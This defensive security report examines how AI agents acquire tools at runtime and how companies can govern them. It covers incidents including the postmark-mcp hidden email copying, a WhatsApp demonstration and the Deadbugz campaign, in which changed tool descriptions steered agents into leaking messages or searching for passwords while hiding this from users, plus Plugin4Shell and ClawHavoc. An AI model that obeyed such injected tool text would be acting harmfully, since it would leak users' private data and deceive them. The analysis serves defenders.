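# Governing the tools an AI agent discovers, installs or writes at runtime

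## How an agent gains new tools, and what default-deny means

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, requests an action, receives the result and continues until the task is finished. Each action goes through a tool, which is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a calendar, a folder of files or an email account. The runtime is the software that runs the loop, shows the model its tools and carries out its requests. An organisation usually reviews an agent's tools before putting it to work, but the set often changes, because a working agent can gain tools from a server, a public catalogue, a software package or code it writes itself. Under a default-deny policy, the runtime refuses anything that nobody has expressly allowed. This policy is hard to apply to an agent that gains tools as it works, because nobody can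 expressly allow a tool before knowing that it exists.

### Tools, tool calls and prompt injection

Before the model acts, the runtime places a list of tools in the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema stating what inputs the tool accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and a value for each input. The call is only text and has no effect on the outside world until the runtime executes it. The runtime then adds the result to the context and the model continues.

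Developers used to connect models to outside services by hand, one service at a time. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, trace the change from 2023, when OpenAI introduced function calling, a structured way for models to call those services. Other companies then built their own mechanisms, and developers had to repeat the work for each platform. In late 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and any runtime with an MCP client can request them. The agent can therefore find and choose tools to suit the task instead of working from a list a developer fixed in advance. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol's release post (2026).

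A model receives both tool descriptions and the user's instructions as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool description that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction. Tool descriptions are an awkward case because the model is supposed to rely on them to learn when a tool is useful.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected one client to both a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the client into exposing the user's messages without notice to the user or approval. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and swapped it later. Connecting the malicious server thus made its tools available and also let its text influence how the agent used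 the trusted server's tools.

### Four routes to a new tool

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent as an office assistant and has approved two tools for it. One reads files in the invoice folder, and the other sends email from the accounts department's address. An employee asks the assistant to convert an invoice to PDF and email it to the customer. The request is legitimate and routine, but the assistant has no PDF tool. It could get one in four ways.

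The company may already have connected the agent to an MCP server for documents. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how the agent's client and the server then communicate. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of every tool it currently offers. The runtime shows these definitions to the model, and the model selects a tool. The client then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns a result.

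That list can change. A PDF converter that was absent in the morning may be there in the afternoon. A server that supports change notices should send one whenever its tools change, and the client then requests the list again. The basic notice doesn't include tool names or describe what changed, so a runtime can identify new tools only if it has kept the old list. Since July 2026, clients receive notices only if they subscribe, and every list comes with a lifetime during which the client may reuse its stored copy, according to Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026). Under the previous revision, servers sent notices without a subscription, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025).

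A tool list can change for ordinary reasons. In a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a participant describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user has signed in, and others that first detect what kind of project is open. Another design starts with a single tool for asking what else is available and adds the full set on request. The July 2026 revision appears to rule out this last design, since a list may no longer vary as a side effect of other requests on the connection. It may still vary over time and with the requesting account's permissions.

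The protocol recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show which tools the model can see. The exchange that updates the tool list has no step for approving the update. The NSA found that a server the user already trusts can often change what it does, or what data it reaches, without fresh approval. Users often do not learn of the change.

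If no connected server can help the assistant, it might find help in a registry, or marketplace, a catalogue from which a user or an agent fetches extensions. The simplest extension is a skill, a folder containing written instructions in a file called SKILL.md and often some scripts. A PDF skill might explain how to lay out an invoice and include a script that converts it to PDF. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@skills*, counted 56,804 public skills in 1,133 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2026. Searching these catalogues is becoming automatic. Google's *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* describes a discovery protocol that lets a client find skills, plugins and MCP servers for a given task before it calls anything.

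A plugin is a larger bundle that a user installs as one unit. It may contain skills and the settings for an MCP server, which supplies the tools. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a marketplace as a catalogue of plugins and where to fetch each one. Since August 2026, several products have shared a plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced support for it in GitHub's own products, and OpenAI's *Package your plugin* explains its use in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Claude Code has its own, similar layout for plugins.

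| Product | Skills | MCP servers | What else a plugin can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | `skills/` | `.mcp.json` | Subagents, hooks and other components |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | `skills/` | `mcp.json` | Assets; hooks only if the user installs the plugin manually in Codex desktop |
| VS Code and Copilot (GitHub) | `skills/` | `mcp.json` | Custom agents, commands, rules and hooks, in a folder that other products ignore |

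The nesting complicates approval. The plugin's MCP settings may contain only a remote server's web address, so a reviewer could read every file in the bundle without seeing the tools. Hooks are commands that the runtime executes at set moments, such as after every edit. The model does not request them, so a check on its tool calls alone would miss them. The same plugin can also do more in one product than in another, as the last column shows. According to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*, the shared format leaves installation, distribution and policy to each product.

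Installing a plugin has effects even in sessions where nobody uses it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code includes the name and description of each skill the model can start on its own in the context on every turn, but loads the full text only when the skill is used. Anything the plugin runs has the user's own privileges. The space these descriptions take up in the context is one reason a company cannot install everything its staff might need. Yin and colleagues argue that an agent can reliably match requests to fewer than a hundred installed skills. They have an interest in a low figure, since they are promoting a protocol that lets an agent read a skill from its address without installing it. Whatever the true number is, the protocol matters for governance because an agent that uses a skill this way bypasses any check made at installation.

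The assistant might instead install a software package, which is code published for other programmers to use. Public registries hold many packages, including PDF converters. Sometimes a package is just a way to distribute a plugin. OpenAI allows a marketplace entry to point to a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and to specify a range of versions rather than a single one. Codex downloads such a package without running its installation scripts, which gives hostile code one less chance to run. An agent with a tool for running commands can download a package itself, without a marketplace. Its list of tools still has the same single entry, "run a command", but that tool can now do more.

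Lastly, the assistant can write the converter itself as a short script and save it for next month's invoices. The idea goes back at least to Voyager, a research agent for the game Minecraft that built up a library of its own working code and reused it (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026, *Agentao*). OpenAI's built-in plugin creator can now generate a plugin folder and a private marketplace entry at the user's request. A home-made tool has no outside publisher to check and no registry that could have screened it. Unless somebody reads the script, the only description of what it does comes from the model that wrote it.

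### Default-deny and least privilege

The principles for dealing with this are older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sets out eight principles for designing systems that control access to data. One of them, which the paper credits to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." This is now called default-deny, and the record of what the policy permits is an allowlist. The opposite, default-allow, allows everything except the items on a denylist.

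Their argument rests on what happens when someone makes a mistake, which is inevitable in a large system because some objects won't get enough thought. A mistake in a list of what is permitted tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the office's allowlist omits a good PDF converter, the invoice doesn't go out and someone complains the same day. But a malicious converter missing from a denylist can still produce a good PDF while perhaps sending a copy of the invoice elsewhere.

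Least privilege is a separate principle under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. A policy can be default-deny and still grant too much. If the company's allowlist has an entry for "email", the assistant may be able to write from any account to anyone. Least privilege would limit it to writing from the accounts address, and possibly only to existing customers. It also limits the harm from a bad decision, since a converter that can read only one invoice and has no network connection cannot leak the rest of the folder.

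Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access to every object. They distrusted reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. A runtime that requests approval for a tool once and then stores "always allow" takes this shortcut. They also warned that protection becomes much more complicated when running programs can request changes to the access rules. To know whether a person can reach a file, one must then also know whether that person can change the rule that keeps them out. The same is true of an assistant that may edit its own settings or install its own plugins. Its allowlist describes only what it can do now, because the assistant partly controls what it will be able to do later.

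### Registration and authorization

A runtime can apply a policy at registration, when a tool becomes visible to the model and callable through the runtime, and at authorization, when the runtime decides whether to carry out a particular call. Jin and colleagues draw this distinction when they describe Agentao, a research runtime in which the model only proposes actions and the runtime allows each one, refuses it or asks a person for confirmation. The decision can depend on the arguments as well as the tool, so the office assistant might send an invoice to a known customer without asking but need confirmation for a new address.

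A runtime needs to control both which tools the model sees and which calls it can make. If it registers every tool a server offers and only refuses bad calls, the tools' descriptions still enter the model's context. The attack in the WhatsApp demonstration worked through a malicious tool's description, which would have stayed in context even if the runtime had refused calls to that tool. If the runtime only hides unapproved tools, a model that can run commands can still install a PDF converter that isn't on its list. Jin and colleagues therefore use a shorter tool list to reduce what the model sees, and leave enforcement to the permission check on each call.

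The missing converter is still a problem, because the company didn't anticipate PDFs when it wrote its allowlist. If the company applies the list strictly, the agent can't finish the task, and the employee finds another way, perhaps with a tool that has fewer safeguards. The company could write broader entries, such as "any tool from this server" or "any plugin from this marketplace", but it would then be approving tools that nobody there has seen, including ones that do not exist yet.

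Otherwise someone or something has to decide when the need arises. The employee is at hand but may know nothing about software. An administrator knows more but takes longer. A registry's operators may have screened the tool, but for all their customers, not specifically for a company with confidential invoices. An automatic check is fast, but if it relies on a language model reading the tool's description, that model can be manipulated in the same way as the agent. Instead of judging the tool itself, the company can also run packages and scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. The NSA advises caution with tools that an agent discovers as it works, unless the organisation can verify their origin or check authorization. Origin is easier to verify, but a tool from a known publisher may still do something the company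 doesn't want, and its next version may behave differently.

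## The postmark-mcp email tool: an approved tool that changed

Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software. Its MCP server, postmark-mcp, whose code is public on GitHub, lets an agent send email through a company's Postmark account. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark copied the code and published it under the same name on npm. The first versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of outgoing email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the change and linked the address to the developer, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

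This was a hostile update, a change that makes an already approved tool act against its users. Security writers also call it a "rug pull". A default-deny runtime could have followed its allowlist exactly and still run the malicious version.

### Fifteen clean versions in two days

Koi describes the developer as a software engineer from Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. It counted fifteen clean versions of the tool. Release dates in other sources show that this clean run lasted about two days, although Koi's account suggests a much longer one, warning that a tool can be legitimate "for months" and become essential to a team's work before it turns malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18, the last one Snyk noted, to 17 September. The Hacker News'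 *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) also dates the upload to 15 September, and puts version 1.0.16 on 17 September. *postmark-mcp v1.0.9* and *postmark-mcp v1.0.18*, two entries from the package-scanning company ReversingLabs, put those versions two days apart.

Snyk dates the change to 25 September in its opening sentence, but this contradicts its own timeline. Koi published its findings that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and by then the package was no longer on npm. The malicious versions were available for eight days at most.

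A developer can publish fifteen versions in an afternoon, so the version number 1.0.15 did not show that the package was well established. Age would have been a better test here. A rule against packages less than two weeks old would have blocked every version, although a waiting period works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime.

Snyk compared version 1.0.15 with version 1.0.18 and found one notable difference, a new line that made the tool for ordinary emails send a hidden copy of each one. The code Snyk published has no such line in the separate tool for emails built from templates, so Koi's statement that the package copied every email is slightly too broad. The model had no way to notice the change, because the tool took the same inputs as before and its result still confirmed that the email was sent and named only the intended recipient.

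Checking each call would not have helped much either. Suppose the office assistant had used this package under a rule that it may email only existing customers. The runtime would have checked the customer's address, allowed the call and passed it to the server, which would then have added the second recipient. Even a sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would not have stopped the copy, because Postmark delivered it.

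### How many emails the package copied

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the outside address. It multiplied the weekly downloads by the share in active use and by the number of emails each organisation sends in a day.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads per week | 1,500 | Counted by npm |
| Share in active use | 20% | Assumed |
| Organisations affected | 300 | 1,500 × 20%, assuming one per active download |
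| Emails per organisation per day | 10 to 50 | Assumed |
| Emails copied per day | 3,000 to 15,000 | 300 × 10 to 300 × 50 |

Koi presents the result as guesswork. If only 2% of the downloads were in active use, the same method would give 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

Downloads are the only figure that was counted, and they don't measure users. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that npm counts a download whenever it serves a package file, including to mirrors, build servers and robots that fetch every package for analysis. Mirrors fetch each new version, usually on the day it appears, and this package went through as many as nineteen versions in two days. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, so Koi's 1,500 "every single week" can't have been a steady rate. Some of those downloads were also of clean versions.

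The package's disappearance is another reason for doubt. Koi says the developer deleted it after Koi asked for an explanation. npm's current policy allows authors to delete a package fairly freely within 72 hours of publication. After that, the package must have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, among other conditions. A package with 1,500 weekly downloads would not have qualified around 25 September. Perhaps most of the downloads came in the first three days, which would fit automatic copying, or perhaps npm removed the package rather than the developer. Snyk says only that the removal probably followed the package's detection.

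Snyk published the code, so none of this puts the theft itself in doubt. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, also lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. The number of emails stolen is still unknown.

### Why deleting the package did not stop it

Deleting the package from npm prevented new downloads there but left the installed copies running, as both Koi and Snyk warned. Once a company has installed the package, the runtime starts the server from files stored on the company's computer, and the server sends email through Postmark without involving npm. Mirrors may have kept copies too, since npm says that dozens of servers outside its control copy each package as soon as it appears.

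Each company therefore had to find the package on its own machines, uninstall it and remove it from the agent's settings. Snyk also advised replacing the Postmark access tokens the agent had used, along with any passwords or keys sent in the emails, because uninstalling the package could not recover what it had already sent.

### Tools that changed without an update

The postmark-mcp developer had to publish a new version to change the tool. Other servers have changed their tools without an update, which is possible because a server sends its tool descriptions again each time a client requests them.

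The WhatsApp demonstration described earlier worked this way. The security company Invariant Labs built a malicious server that offered a random fact of the day, then changed its description the second time it started (*WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, April 2025). The new description contained instructions for the model to redirect WhatsApp messages and include the user's message history in them. The attack only required the agent to read this text, so sandboxing the server would not have prevented it.

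Cursor and Claude Desktop, the applications that Invariant Labs names, asked the user to confirm each message. But the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and the start of an ordinary greeting, while the stolen text was out of view to the right. The attack changed only the text alongside the approved WhatsApp server in the model's context, not the server itself.

Attackers have since tried the technique outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes an August 2026 campaign built around a server called productivity-suite. The server offered two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. After a client's third tool call, it replaced its descriptions and prompts with instructions to look for passwords, access keys and similar files and to hide this from the user. The code for this was in the server from the start, but a short test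 would have found nothing wrong because the change came only after the third call.

The July 2026 revision of MCP appears to rule out this kind of change, but an attacker has no reason to obey it. Fogel documents attempts to spread the server but does not establish that it stole anything. On 10 August, one GitHub account proposed changes to 23 unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Most of the proposals would have added the server to a project's MCP settings, and no project had accepted one when Fogel reviewed them.

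The NSA's warning that a trusted server can often change without new approval also applies to honest servers, whose operators may keep making small improvements in the background. Users typically approve access to an account or click "allow" for a single action, and some products can't record even those decisions.

### What an approval covers

A company's allowlist can identify an approved tool by its name, its publisher, its exact version, a copy of its description or a record of how it behaved in tests. This choice determines which changes to the tool cancel its approval. The table applies each kind of entry to the three cases, assuming the company had already approved the tool in its harmless form.

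| The approval is tied to | postmark-mcp | WhatsApp demonstration | Deadbugz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |
| Publisher's account | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |
| Exact version of the code | Lapses at 1.0.16 | Still valid | Still valid |
| Tool description | Still valid | Lapses at the second launch | Lapses after the third call |
| Responses to test inputs | Still valid | Probably still valid | Probably still valid |

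Approving a tool by name gives the least protection. The copied package had the same name as the genuine project, and according to Postmark, it had never published its server on npm before the incident. Anyone who approved "postmark-mcp" there had approved the wrong tool, even while its code was harmless. Checking the publisher would have helped a company that accepted only Postmark, because Postmark's documentation did not list the package. But if the company had vetted and accepted the npm account, its approval would have covered the malicious version too, since the same account published every version.

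Approving only version 1.0.15 would have kept the hidden copy out. npm does not allow anyone to change a version after publication, so the malicious line could arrive only in a new one. The company would have to take the version number from npm rather than from the server, because the code Snyk printed for version 1.0.18 still reports its version to clients as 1.0.0. Fixing the version, known as pinning, gives less protection with a remote server, because its operator runs it on another computer and can replace it at any time. Even with local software, pinning one package may not pin the others it depends on. The settings file Snyk printed lists five other packages that postmark-mcp needs, each with a range of acceptable versions.

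Fogel recommends that the client store a fingerprint of a server's tool definitions when the user approves the server. If a definition later changed, the client would alert the user and require a new approval before the changed tool could influence sensitive actions. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* offers a free program that does something similar, sitting between the agent and its servers and asking for manual approval of updates. Comparing definitions would have exposed the new instructions in the WhatsApp demonstration and in Deadbugz, but it would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, whose code changed while its tool definitions stayed the same.

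The company cares about how a tool behaves, but behaviour is hard to record. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a tool a set of test inputs at approval and storing its responses. Before later use, the client repeats a secret random selection of those tests and compares the answers. In an eleven-week check of 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers, 7 tools began to respond differently although their version numbers had not changed. These changes were not necessarily attacks, but they show that a fixed version does not guarantee that a tool will keep behaving the same way. In a separate experiment with an agent and deliberately altered tools, the check reduced the number of tasks affected by false results from 15 to 9 out of 16.

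Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect theft that leaves a tool's responses unchanged. The hidden copy in postmark-mcp was this kind of theft, because the tool still reported an ordinary successful delivery. Testing an email tool also means sending real emails, unless the company has a safe test account. With such an account, a tester could find the extra recipient, but only by checking evidence from outside the tool, such as Postmark's own delivery log.

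Combining an exact version with a stored description would have cancelled the approval in all three cases, but it would still leave gaps. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on MCP systems, lists hostile changes to packages that a server depends on, and series of small changes that each look harmless. The combination would also interrupt users often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined every entry in the official public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, packages or web address between versions, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan believes most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry does not store tool definitions, so the study could not count changes like those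 in Deadbugz.

Past changes are a poor guide to which servers need attention, so asking for approval again only when a server looks suspicious is risky, though it would reduce interruptions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed an MCP registry for 89 days and found that rechecking servers based on their past changes missed too many descriptions that needed rechecking. It recommends tying each approval to the content approved and rechecking everything at intervals.

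Someone must then judge each change, and some changes are much harder to judge than others. In Deadbugz, the new descriptions contained open requests for passwords and keys, and an office employee shown the old and new text side by side might well have refused the change. In postmark-mcp, the employee would have seen a new version number and identical descriptions. To refuse that update for the right reason, someone had to read the code and notice one added line.

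## Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that was not checked

Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept the malicious line out, but a pin works only if the installing software checks that it received the pinned version. On 17 September 2026, AIR's article *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four major coding agents skipped this check when they installed plugins: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR sells security products for AI agents.

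### How a pin works

A pin relies on a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file or folder. The same contents always give the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one, so a program can check whether two copies match by comparing their hashes.

A reviewer reads one version of a plugin and approves it. Someone then writes that version's hash into the marketplace's catalogue, next to the address of the publisher's code repository. When an agent installs the plugin, it fetches the files from that repository. It should then hash them, compare the result with the hash in the catalogue and stop if they differ.

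For a small example, suppose the plugin is a single file containing one sentence. The table uses SHA-1, a common hash function that produces 40 characters.

| | Contents of the file | SHA-1 hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | `2fd4e1c67a2d28fced849ee1bb76e7391b93eb12` | The catalogue records this hash |
| Download on Monday | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | `2fd4e1c67a2d28fced849ee1bb76e7391b93eb12` | Match: install |
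| Download on Tuesday | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | `de9f2c7fd25e1b3afad3e85a0bd17d9b100db4b3` | No match: stop |

The installer can detect even a one-letter change by comparing hashes, without identifying which letter changed. The comparison doesn't show whether the change was an attack or a corrected typo, so a person has to review the new version before anyone records a new hash.

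Many plugins come from repositories that use Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Git calls each saved snapshot of a project a commit and identifies it by a hash, which depends on every file in the snapshot and on details such as the author, the date and the earlier history. Pinning a plugin to a commit therefore covers its scripts, written instructions and settings together.

### The missing comparison

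The four agents used the pinned hash to request the right commit but did not check that they had received it. The request normally returned the right code, which may explain why four separate teams made the same mistake. But anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code. The agent would then still report a clean installation at the pinned commit (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

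If the office assistant had installed its PDF converter this way, the company's records would have listed the approved hash, but nobody would have reviewed the code that was actually installed. The allowlist would have been correct, and the reviewer would have done nothing wrong. Because a plugin runs with the user's privileges, the substituted code could have accessed any file or system the employee could.

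An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository but not of the marketplace. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists ways this could happen: a plugin author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes owners. AIR says its earlier research found 925 skills hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR calls Plugin4Shell a "zero-click" flaw because the substituted plugin could be installed without any action by the user.

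Constantin says the fix is a single line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which commit is in the folder and stops unless it matches the pin. This check belongs in the agent because the agent installs the plugin. AIR says a marketplace can block one form of the attack by restricting which code-hosting sites it accepts, but this does not protect Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the flaw.

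### Fixes and vendors' responses

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June, three months before publishing. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

| Agent | First fixed version | Vendor's response | Public record of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June | The release notes do not mention it |
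| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI added the check, and AIR verified it on 12 August | The changelog has an entry for it |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had released no fix by 21 September | No changelog entry by 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch a product it is retiring | None |

Anyone who keeps Claude Code or Codex up to date has had the fix for months. Codex had reached version 0.172.0 by 24 November, according to oaoage's *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (2026). Copilot's position is more awkward, because GitHub's documentation says that later changes to a plugin's repository don't affect a pinned installation, and the missing check undermines that guarantee.

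Google moved Gemini CLI's consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Antigravity gained an in-app plugin marketplace in September, according to Digital Matters' *Antigravity Plugins, Plan Review and Sandboxing* (2026). AIR does not list Antigravity among the affected products, but that alone doesn't show that it checks its pins. People who still use Gemini CLI are unlikely to get a fix.

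A company using an unpatched agent can copy each reviewed plugin into its own repository and install it from there. The original publisher then cannot change what the agent receives, but the company has to add updates itself. Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins point to. An allowlist of marketplaces helps with the first, but a trusted marketplace may still list a plugin whose repository belongs to someone else.

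### What AIR established

The best public confirmation is OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.146.0, which lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", the check that AIR says was missing. The evidence for Claude Code is weaker because the version number and Anthropic's confirmation both come from AIR. As of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. Many companies use CVE numbers to find out which of their programs need an update.

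In the headline of its article, AIR says the flaw affected millions of agents. That refers to how many agents had the flaw, not how many people were attacked through it. AIR's summary of the findings gives no example of a criminal using the flaw. The hijacked skills in its earlier research show that attackers can take over repositories, but not that anyone has bypassed a pin.

AIR also has products to sell. Its article says that businesses using Air Marketplace and Air Filter were not affected, but that no marketplace can fully close the gap. Both statements could be true if Air Filter does some checking itself, or if Air Marketplace accepts only certain hosts and its customers did not use Gemini CLI. AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability for AI agents, but that depends on a narrow definition, since postmark-mcp had reached users through a package registry a year earlier.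 These points cast little doubt on the flaw itself, which OpenAI's repair corroborates.

### Integrity checks and Agent Plugins 1.0

Agent Plugins 1.0, the shared plugin format, came out on 6 August 2026, when the vendors already knew about Plugin4Shell. AWS, Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published it, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day, according to GitHub. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google therefore worked on both the standard and an affected product.

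The standard mainly specifies how files are arranged inside a plugin. Apache Magpie, an open-source project that adopted the format, describes a conformant plugin as a folder with a `plugin.json` file that declares which schema it follows. That description includes no hash of the plugin's contents. A hash inside the folder would add little protection, because anyone able to replace the plugin could replace the hash too. The trusted copy of the hash has to be stored somewhere the publisher cannot edit, such as a marketplace catalogue or the company's own records.

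The Agent Plugins standard leaves installation, including comparing a downloaded plugin with its pin, to each client (the product that loads the plugin). Vercel describes the standard's conformance checklist for clients as the minimum requirements for discovering and loading plugins. Loading happens after installation, and a client can read a correctly arranged folder even if it contains the wrong version.

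A product that supports the standard does not necessarily check its pins. Codex added support in version 0.147.0 on 7 August, according to *Agent Plugins 1.0* (2026), an article about the new format, so every version of Codex that supports the format also has the Plugin4Shell repair. GitHub Copilot supported the format at launch too, but it had no reported repair seven weeks later. A company choosing between products would have to ask each vendor how it verifies a pinned plugin.

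### What a correct pin leaves open

Many installations have no pin to check. In its advice on securing Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) warns that without a fixed version or content hash, a user who reruns an installation can get whatever is in the repository at that moment. One bad commit would then reach everyone who installs the plugin before somebody removes that commit.

Even when a plugin is pinned and the pin is checked, the hash covers only the plugin's own files. A skill's instructions might tell the agent to read a web page for the latest advice, and the page's owner can rewrite the page without changing the skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR used this gap in June 2026 to get a harmless test skill past every scanner it tried. Remote MCP servers have the same weakness.

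A reviewer can look for such links and ask the publisher to put the linked text inside the plugin, where the hash will cover it. This works for stable text such as a style guide, but not for live data such as exchange rates. The company has to treat any live data the agent fetches as unreviewed text that may contain a prompt injection, however carefully it checked the skill.

A plugin's dependencies, the other programs it needs, raise a similar problem. For example, Arcjet publishes a plugin that gives coding agents security advice. The plugin calls a separate command-line program for signing in and managing sites, and one of the suggested ways to run that program always fetches the latest version. A company could pin the plugin correctly and still run different code when the program is updated. Arcjet also offers downloadable releases for companies that want to distribute the program internally,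 so an administrator could pin its version too.

Dependencies often have dependencies of their own, and each needs a recorded version and hash. Package managers can store these in a lockfile, which lists everything they installed. The lockfile helps only if the installer follows it next time, just as a pin helps only if the agent checks it. Red Hat points out that trust also spreads while a plugin is running, since a skill can invoke a command that calls a script, which can contact an MCP server. The user agreed to the installation but may never have seen these later steps.

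### Pinning and security updates

A pin blocks good updates as well as bad ones. If the publisher of the PDF converter fixes a flaw that exposes invoices, a company with a pinned copy keeps the flaw until someone approves the new version. The fix may also make the old version riskier, since attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw.

The same problem applies to the agent's own software. A company that tested Claude Code 2.1.179, the first version with the Plugin4Shell repair, and stayed on it would have missed the security fixes in version 2.1.251, which was out by late August. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists fixes for a flaw that could let the agent's file tools read or write outside the approved location, another that let a marketplace entry point to commands outside the plugin's own folder, and a third that could let search tools ignore a rule against reading certain files.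 All three flaws weaken limits that a default-deny policy relies on.

Plugin4Shell shows how a policy of reading the release notes and accepting only security fixes can fail. The nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 covered matters such as dropped connections, scrolling and faster plugin loading, according to Digital Matters. An administrator looking for security fixes would have had no reason to install it, and would not have learned of the flaw until AIR published three months later. Leaving the fix out of the notes does have a benefit while other products remain unrepaired, because a clear note could help attackers find the same flaw in them.

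Reviewing every update in full is hard because these products change so quickly. Codex went from version 0.147.0 on 7 August to 0.172.0 on 24 November. If OpenAI used every number in between, it released 25 new versions in 109 days, or about one every four days. A small company cannot read that much code, so in practice it has to trust OpenAI for the agent itself.

The company can still treat the agent and its plugins differently. Updates to the agent come from a vendor the company already depends on and often repair the controls that contain everything else, so the case for installing them quickly is strong. A plugin from an unfamiliar publisher can stay pinned until someone reads the changes, and a plugin that only formats invoices can wait longer than one that handles passwords. This still leaves the company exposed if the vendor's own update is bad or if nobody reviews an urgent plugin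 fix. Similarly, the two-week waiting period that would have blocked postmark-mcp would also delay a security fix by two weeks, unless someone could approve it sooner.

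## ClawHub: screening an open marketplace of skills

Pinning keeps a skill at the version somebody reviewed, but many skills on public marketplaces have never had a human reviewer. A company that wants to use them must either read each one or rely on the marketplace's own checks. ClawHub, the marketplace for an AI agent called OpenClaw, had almost no checks at first, and in early 2026 attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills. Its operators then added automatic scanners.

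OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then briefly Moltbot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It can run commands, change files and use the network, so it can reach almost everything its user can unless the user puts it in a sandbox. Skills have the same access. Most users find skills on ClawHub, according to *From Automation to Infection* (2026) by VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs at once.

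Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven attackers published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. Koi, which had discovered the change to postmark-mcp, disclosed the attack the next day and named it ClawHavoc. It had checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. SC Media reported that all but six appeared to belong to one campaign.

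The count soon rose, and by 5 February Antiy CERT had found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history, which includes skills the marketplace had already removed. Twelve accounts had uploaded them, and two of those accounts had uploaded 90%. Many of the packages were copies of each other. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovered 597 of the reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after deduplication.

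The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers, email tools and other ordinary utilities. A 16 February update to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) added PDF tools and fake security scanners to the list, so an employee looking for the missing PDF converter could have come across a malicious one.

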